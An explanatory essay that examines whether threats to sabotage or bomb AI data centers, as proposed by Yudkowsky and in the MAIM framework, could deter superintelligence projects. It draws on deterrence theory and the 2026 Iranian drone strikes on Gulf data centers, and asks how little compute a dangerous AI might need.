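# Sabotage as a Deterrent When Dangerous AI Needs Little Compute

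## What do the sabotage proposals threaten, and what do they assume?

Several proposals for preventing dangerously powerful AI rely on the threat that if a state tries to build it, other states will sabotage or bomb the data centers it uses. These buildings hold thousands of specialized chips, and companies use them to train their largest models. Proponents worry most about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They doubt that anyone could control such a system, and some also fear the state that did control it.

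Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and, if necessary, airstrikes on data centers that defied it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argued that great powers would sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance with or without a treaty, a standoff it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Both proposals were written when the most capable AI came from huge, expensive, conspicuous sites. If a dangerous system needed only modest hardware, there would be much less to attack.

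### Training, weights and compute

A large AI model consists mostly of a list of numbers, its weights. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, puts the count at hundreds of billions. Engineers write a relatively short program that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces the kind of output they want. This process is called training, and a training run is the whole computation that produces a model. Because a long run can crash, engineers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained weights from which they can resume.

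Inference means running a model after training, for example to answer a question or write code. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. The weights are a file, so anyone who copies it has the model, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure the total compute of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. They often measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a data-center AI chip introduced in 2022. A thousand H100-equivalents is any collection of chips with the same combined speed as a thousand H100s.

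Strategists care about compute because it predicts capability fairly well and because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard benchmarks, and scaling trends that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. But those trends don't fix how much compute a given capability needs. Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability that training methods yield per unit of compute, so developers can reach the same capability with less hardware.

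### Denial, punishment and compellence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the consequences look too severe or the act look unlikely to succeed. The second approach is called deterrence by denial. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car. A thief who sees a camera, an anti-theft device and nothing on the seats will probably try another car.

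Deterrence by punishment threatens an aggressor with a separate penalty rather than reducing its chance of success. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis that applies deterrence theory to the sabotage proposals, gives the example of economic sanctions against a military aggressor. (The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, but represents only Abecassis's views.) Sanctions don't stop the attack, but they are meant to leave the aggressor worse off even if it wins.

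A threat to bomb a data center counts as denial because the bombs would end the project itself, whereas a threat to bomb a naval base in response to an AI project would be punishment. Abecassis, drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr, holds that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But a denial threat may not deter a determined state if it can't come close to guaranteeing that the project will fail.

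Compellence is the use of threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had already begun to install missiles when President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and threatened an invasion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and the United States agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Scholars generally find compellence harder than deterrence, partly because a deterred government can deny that it ever planned to act, whereas a compelled one has to back down publicly. The distinction matters for AI because large projects are already under way. A warning against a step that no developer has yet taken is deterrence, but a demand to shut down a running program is compellence, even if the people making it call it deterrence.

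### An airstrike to enforce a treaty

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He thought six months was far too short and proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used for AI), track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use for training. They would lower the ceiling over the years as algorithms became more efficient.

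Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted them to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and he argued that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

The 2026 essay restates the plan with more attention to order and predictability. States would gather the expensive chips into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, they would use conventional force. Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he says, the great powers should tell it plainly to shut the site down or have it destroyed. He wants the rule to be so clear that nobody ever breaks it. He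 also argues that partial measures, such as closing one company or banning data centers in one country, achieve almost nothing because the same chips go to somebody else.

When extracts of the TIME article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty isn't treaty enforcement. Another replied that a state that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built biological weapons might also face force from the convention's members. The objection seems right as a description, since for a country outside the treaty the strike is simply coercion. But the treaty changes which countries are left to coerce. If the United States and China have both signed, the likely targets are weaker states facing a united coalition. The plan is much less useful if either of them refuses to join.

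### Sabotage without a treaty

MAIM starts from the great-power rivalry that Yudkowsky's treaty would have to overcome. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will interfere before a state finishes building superintelligence, because the rivals lose whether or not that state keeps control of the system. If it loses control, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, for instance by finding an enemy's missile submarines or by building a missile defense that cancels nuclear deterrence.

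Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They illustrate it with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rivals also can't count on the leader to be cautious. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

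The means of interference form an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses ordered from mild to severe.

| Rung | What the rival state does | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' communications, devices and facilities | None yet; it identifies what to target |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, secretly degrades training or makes chips fail more often | Denial that the target may not notice |
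| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centers or their power plants, or deletes code | Open denial |
| Kinetic attack | Physically strikes data centers or their power plants | Denial by military force |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers, or threatens assets unrelated to AI | Denial mixed with punishment |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely mostly on the lower rungs and call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". But sabotage that the target mistakes for an ordinary fault slows the project without deterring anyone. They therefore call for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, even if particular operations stay secret.

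Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because, in their view, nobody has to set it up; states only have to recognize their situation. They argue that spying on and sabotaging a large AI project is relatively easy, that states have the motive, and that a government that understands this will expect its own bid for dominance to fail. They deny that they advocate attacks and say they are describing a dynamic, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did. They are less consistent about whether the dynamic exists yet. In their abstract, they say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in their answers to common questions, they say it "may soon exist". Abecassis asks why nobody yet observes such threats or sabotage, beyond export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that norms will shift as security officials grasp the stakes,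 and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to prepare. Their forecast is plausible, but in making it they concede that the deterrent is not yet fully in place.

Yudkowsky's airstrike enforces an agreement, so it requires one, whereas MAIM needs only two states that distrust each other. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an unapproved cluster of chips is enough to trigger a strike, whatever its owner plans to do with it. Under MAIM, states threaten "destabilizing" projects and leave ordinary AI services alone, so they have to know what a rival's chips are being used for.

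In practice the gap narrows somewhat. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium toothless if it has neither verification nor the threat of force, but they want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, agreements not to fortify data centers, and perhaps joint off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty and that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They also stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, is preemptive. A state sabotages a project because it looks dangerous, without waiting for an attack. The risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim never establishes who did it.

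### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis turns the general literature on deterrence into a checklist for judging whether such a threat would work. The checklist uses the idea of a red line, the act that is said to trigger the threatened response.

1. A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line, which means detecting violations accurately.
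3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The threat is credible as to capability: the target believes that the other side has the technical means to carry it out.
5. The threat is credible as to will: the target believes that the other side would go through with it despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost is potent enough to outweigh what the target stands to gain on balance.
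7. The target responds to costs and benefits. Perfect rationality isn't necessary, but they have to enter into its decisions.

He illustrates the framework with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. China would have to cross that line to seize the island by force.

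On his reading, MAIM does worse at nearly every step. It has particular trouble with the sixth condition, because a threat that only delays the project may not outweigh a prize such as permanent security or world dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, add in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat has value even then. The racing state has to spend on protection instead of research, it has reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and it reveals its intentions by refusing all transparency. These are real disadvantages, but they are reasons to expect a slower and more visible race. To argue that states would abandon the race, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on their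 belief that no state would continue if it expected such a robust response.

### The dispute over red lines

Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly on the first three conditions, because it has no red line that is effective, clear and monitorable. The best candidate is Hendrycks's, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Software companies will have legitimate reasons to run many AI programmers, and a decisive weapon could follow soon after, perhaps too soon for a foreign government to notice and respond. The line is also easy to approach gradually, because each new model speeds up AI research a little more and no single increment obviously justifies an attack.

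Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make automated research possible, has other problems. Progress tends to be general, so a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training or better software around it. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections.

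Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves wrong, they add, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts likewise enforce standards such as "reasonable" conduct without defining them in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which has many competing definitions) would not work. But they think a vague line, combined with continuing talks and a few early, mild acts of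 sabotage, could show a rival where the danger lies.

This is a good answer to the third condition and a much weaker one to the second. Everyone can see that a power grid has collapsed or that Taiwan has been invaded, and the ambiguity is over how much damage the deterring state will tolerate or what it will do in return. An intelligence recursion would take place on chips that look the same from outside whether they are designing a new AI or answering customers' questions, so the reply still depends on espionage or inspection good enough to tell the difference. Abecassis would move the line to things that are easier to see, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute in data centers. That brings his position close to Yudkowsky's and makes the threat depend even more on the size of the hardware.

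### What both proposals assume about the target

Both proposals assume that the site is large. Hendrycks and colleagues picture an American superintelligence project as a desert compound, "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Hendrycks and Khoja describe billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Yudkowsky's ceiling on training compute also assumes that dangerous training will keep needing enough compute for outsiders to detect. His ceiling falls over time because he recognized that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, but each time it falls, enforcers have to find smaller operations.

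They also assume that such sites are few, so that intelligence services can watch all of them and a government can threaten each one. Yudkowsky's plan is meant to keep them few by treating any large cluster outside its supervised data centers as a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly allow that such sites could stop being few. They suggest that inspections carried out by AI could help "in the far future", when development needs less centralization or less compute, but they give no more specific estimate of when that will be.

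The rival must then find the site in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, define breakout time as the time a state needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI. Other states have to detect the work and respond within that period. They think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this may not last. If a little further training could make an existing model dangerous, other states might get very little warning. MAIM can draw on spies as well as satellites. A spy who reads a researcher's messages can learn of a project of any size, but has to know which researchers to watch.

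Finally, the proposals assume that destroying the site will stop the project. Abecassis has doubts about this even for large sites. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI programs, and both programs slowed down but continued. He admits that the sample is small, and a game reflects its designer's assumptions. Still, a checkpoint stored in another city would survive the bombs that destroy the chips, and its owner could resume the run on other hardware. The strike delays the project only until the owner finds that hardware, which takes less time if the project needs less compute.

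## How exposed are large data centers to attack?

The threat of sabotage should work best against the largest AI data centers, because they are expensive, easy to find and slow to replace. Even there, the threat has weaknesses that would remain no matter how much compute a dangerous system needed.

### Size, cost and visibility

In November 2026 the largest AI data center was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the power available to the site's computers as about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. The next largest were Elon Musk's Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about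 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rule of thumb that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about two-thirds of it for servers and networking. By that estimate, New Carlisle has about $39 billion invested at a single site.

Epoch AI finds large data centers by searching commercial satellite images for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling equipment, which most modern AI sites have to place outdoors because their chips give off so much heat. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site. They can estimate a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling units, and building permits often supply further details. An intelligence agency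 with its own satellites should do at least as well.

The method has gaps. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This is partly because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, but it also says that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. By its cost figures, a 100-megawatt site would cost nearly $4 billion. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

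Satellite images also can't show who is renting a data center or what its chips are doing, so although a country can be fairly sure of finding a gigawatt site, it can't be as sure what the site is for. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes much the same objection to MAIM as Abecassis, that a rival's progress is hard to observe reliably.

### Why large sites are hard to protect

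Hendrycks and Khoja consider it difficult to move a frontier site underground but don't estimate the cost. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September 2026 that the United Arab Emirates was considering underground data centers. An underground site would still need electricity and a way to release its heat at the surface, so an attacker could target the cooling plant instead of the chips. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Data centers' usual fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground.

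Attackers may not need explosives. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states can access their information. Lax security helps a saboteur, but it also reduces the motive for sabotage. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China could very likely steal an American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A state that expects to copy the winner's system has less reason to risk a war over it, unless it lacks the chips to run the copy at scale.

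Chip supply is another weak point. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block it for months or years, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress the reliance on Taiwan for AI chips. A blockade would not affect chips already installed. It would matter most after a strike, when the owner had to replace the chips, the most expensive part of the site.

Developers could fix some of these vulnerabilities, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that doing so soon would take so much time and effort that the developer would lose ground in the AI race.

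### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating across the Gulf after American and Israeli forces killed its supreme leader the day before. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and says it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose.

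The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports damage to the buildings and their power supply. Firefighters also shut off the generators, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage inside. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Kahn lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the things that stopped working across the region.

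AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers with their own power and cooling that can take over from one another. The Emirati region has three, and the drones hit two of them at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they were designed for a local problem such as a fire.

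Iran hit AWS's Bahrain region again a few weeks later, and Tom's Hardware reports another strike in early April that left several zones completely down. On April 30, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site.

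On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in one of the three Emirati zones. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

AWS urged customers to switch to its American, European and Asia-Pacific regions, EnterpriseAM reported. By September, AWS said, most had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

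### What the strikes imply for a training project

The strikes leave little doubt that large data centers are physically exposed to attack. Iran, whose forces are far weaker than those of the United States, used drones and missiles to keep data centers owned by Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, out of action for more than six months. But Iran attacked repeatedly and AWS had to make repairs in a conflict zone, so the length of the outage doesn't show how long a single raid would disable a data center.

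It is less clear how a training project would have fared. Cloud providers sell the ability to move work between sites, and the jobs that left the Gulf presumably fitted into spare capacity elsewhere. A training run that fills a gigawatt site is harder to move, because its owner would have to find another site of that size and displace the work already running there. The run would lose little data, though, if its engineers had kept a recent checkpoint at another site. The AWS customers who permanently lost data were those without a copy elsewhere.

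The episode also doesn't test whether a threat of sabotage would stop an AI project, because Iran's situation and aims were different. Iran was already at war with the United States, and it hit sites in neighboring countries. Under MAIM, a state at peace would have to attack a nuclear power's project, probably on that power's own soil. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building an AI system. RUSI thinks Iran probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers, and suggests that it also wanted to frighten off foreign investors and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

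The strikes may have deterred companies from building data centers in the Gulf, but they don't seem to have deterred building overall. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but Tom's Hardware notes that well over a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease. That delay could have other causes. Amazon was still planning to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

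### Delay and escalation

Destroying a gigawatt site might only delay its owner. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild it or move the training to another facility. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is a rough guide to the delay if the owner can still buy chips and nobody attacks again.

The owner might not have to wait that long. Colossus 2 has only 9% less power than New Carlisle. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a site with twice the capacity of the destroyed one would open about seven months later, though another company might own it. A government that had taken charge of the effort could reassign that site.

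An attacker would have to hit many places to stop a national program. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hundreds seems too many for interrupting one training run at one site, but more reasonable if the aim is to keep a determined country from trying again.

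Better defenses could push rivals toward more dangerous attacks. Much of MAIM's escalation ladder consists of cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and a project that could block these would leave its rivals with missiles. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney therefore suggests that a government that favors MAIM should stop short of the strongest cybersecurity and build its data centers in remote places. He also notes that if China fired its long-range missiles with conventional warheads, the United States apparently couldn't be sure they weren't nuclear.

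Even a cyberattack carries some risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as an example of a vague but effective threat. The same threat could deter sabotage of AI projects as well as attacks on the power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite a version of it from the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a reason for China not to attack an American AI project.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia and may start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lend them some support in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that states have an incentive to wage preventive war if they believe advanced AI will give its owner a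 decisive advantage. That explains the motive for war, but a policy of sabotage also requires each side to prepare attacks, and a rival that discovers the preparations may take them for the start of a war.

### The price of giving up

Even if the attacker is able and willing to carry out sabotage, the target may still decide to race, because giving up would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary on MAIM (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), makes this argument.

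A state that races to build superintelligence under threat of sabotage is making a bet. Let V be the value it places on superintelligence, p its chance of finishing despite the sabotage, and C its loss if the sabotage succeeds, including the wrecked hardware. If giving up is worth zero, racing is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive whenever p is greater than C/(V + C). If C is the $39 billion that New Carlisle cost and V is $1 trillion, the state should race if it thinks its chance of success is above about 4%. A government that expected permanent military dominance would put V far higher and accept even worse odds.

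The objection overstates how similar the two losses are. MAIM's proponents want to leave ordinary AI services alone, so a state that gives up only the dangerous project keeps its data centers and the income from them, while a state that carries on could lose both. Attacks on the power grid or a wider war would raise C much further, but an attacker has the most reason to avoid those steps.

Giving up may also have a negative payoff if the rival keeps going. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could use it to prevent the strike. The threat of a strike therefore gives a government that has already decided to race a reason to hurry.

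### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is to be true. In his analysis, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Premise | Credence | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
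| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% | China wouldn't trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war, and China may agree to slow down too | The program may continue underground or across several sites |

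The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney presents this as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. By his own definitions, that chance is 42%, the product of the first two probabilities, because the second premise already requires a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way. It also excludes the outcome that MAIM's proponents would like best, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races, so China has nothing to attack.

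One reader who commented on the essay preferred probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. However, the 95% covered only sabotage milder than direct strikes, such as cyberattacks, whether or not it caused a six-month delay. The reader put the chance of direct strikes at about 20% and was unsure whether anything milder would slow the United States much.

Delaney says compute is "currently very centralized" and relatively easy to destroy, in answer to the worry that American development would continue. The six-month delay in his second premise also depends on compute being centralized and vulnerable. Both of his 60% figures would have to be lower if a dangerous project could run on a site too small for satellites to pick out.

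## How little compute could a dangerous AI need?

The most capable AI models are trained in enormous data centers, but that may only reflect current training methods. People learn to do science and run companies without a data center. If researchers found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, they might train a dangerous system on a small fraction of the hardware that frontier developers use now.

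### Estimates from the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would need to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He gave most weight to an approach that estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what a person can do. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and used the physics of energy consumption to set an upper bound.

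He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) would be enough, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹. An H100, a chip from 2022, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by his central estimate a single H100 could in principle do as much computing as a brain.

These estimates assume the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. The computer would also need enough memory, and fast enough connections to it, to keep the processor busy. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

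Carlsmith's numbers are for running a brain-like system, and training usually takes far more compute. One image classifier he mentions needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ to train. Treating a person's upbringing as the training run gives a rough estimate of training compute. Someone aged 31 has lived for about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, and Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶.

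### Byrnes's argument for a cheap learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects the requirement to be near the bottom of that range. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one general-purpose learning algorithm that begins with random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. Evolution also changed the brain's design little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah.

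Byrnes concludes that there is a much more powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. He doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence, because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. He guesses that something like one gaming GPU would be enough to train the new kind of AI and to run it at human level and human speed. That would be a thousandth of the training compute used for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate is something like 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish training in a couple of weeks.

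If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so governments would gain little from knowing where all the giant data centers are. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he says nobody really knows.

He doesn't defend the compute figure in this essay, and it depends on his views about how the brain computes. Spread over a billion seconds, 2 × 10²² FLOP is only 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to the lowest rate that Carlsmith found plausible. It is easier to support the weaker claim that human-level AI could need much less compute than today's models. Even Carlsmith's central rate, over the same billion seconds, gives a total of a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

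### What evolution may have supplied in advance

The lifetime calculation leaves out the evolution that came before the person's birth. The genome specifies the brain's structure, learning rules and drives, which natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that history counts as part of the training, the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low.

The size of the human genome is a partial answer. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, whereas a large AI model has hundreds of billions of weights. Evolution can't have passed down the equivalent of a trained model, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning after birth.

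But finding a short recipe can take a very long search. A critic commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, yet researchers took many years to work it out. Engineers do have an advantage over evolution, since they can study working brains. Byrnes expects that once they understand the broad outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly.

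The commenters also disagreed about whether a brain-like method would arrive gradually. One argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so an AI with some of the brain's tricks should work before an AI with all of them. Another replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a finished engine part by part may not have a working engine until the last part is in place. Byrnes similarly thinks brain-like AI will do nothing that LLMs can't do until it is almost complete, and that superintelligence will then take 0 to 30 person-years of further work.

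If dangerous AI arrived gradually, rivals would have some warning and probably a large target. The critic expects the first versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. By the estimate above, that is about 10²⁷ FLOP, which only a very large data center could supply in a month. On this view, somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

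Surpassing people may also take more compute than matching them. The critic estimates from the record of AI systems that play the board game Go that strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute than skilled human play. If the same ratio held for general intelligence, and matching people took 10²⁴ FLOP, strongly surpassing them would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratio might not carry over, because Go is a narrow game. A developer could also make a human-level system more dangerous by running it faster or in many copies, without training it further.

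Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after people could have invented them. The first dangerous system therefore seems more likely to come from gradual progress. The brain is better evidence about how much compute a mature method would need, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a reasonable central guess for that amount.

### Chips and power

Assuming a training run gets 40% of an H100's top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, one chip does about 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days (2.6 million seconds). The table below uses this rate for runs at the top, middle and bottom of the lifetime estimates. Its power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and its costs on Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* equates a gigawatt with the demand of roughly a million American homes.

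| Training run | H100s needed for 30 days | Power | Homes with the same demand | Rough cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 135 megawatts | 135,000 | $5 billion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,400 | $50 million |
| 10²² FLOP | 10 | 14 kilowatts | 14 | $500,000 |

The run in the first row, at 10²⁶ FLOP, is no longer especially large. Colossus 2, the biggest known AI data center by computing capacity, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and could finish it in about two days. But a site built to do the run in a month would still be conspicuous, and a state could threaten that site as the sabotage proposals describe.

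A 10²⁴ FLOP run would need little more than 1 megawatt, and Epoch AI already has trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts. Many companies and nearly any government could afford such a run. The hardware for a 10²² FLOP run would fit in two standard AI servers.

A developer willing to take longer could use fewer chips. A 10²⁴ FLOP run spread over a year instead of a month needs about 80 chips drawing 110 kilowatts. A developer might also be able to split a larger run between several sites. However, the table covers only one successful run, and some models might need extra chips just to hold them in memory.

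### How quickly training gets more efficient

The hardware requirement could shrink even if nobody copies the brain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Its best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

Researchers have two main ways to measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They can pick a benchmark score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it over time, or they can fit a statistical model to data on compute, capability and release dates. Both approaches have little data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and new models quickly max out each benchmark. Some trend lines are based on so few models that they imply an absurd 30,000-fold fall in required compute in a year.

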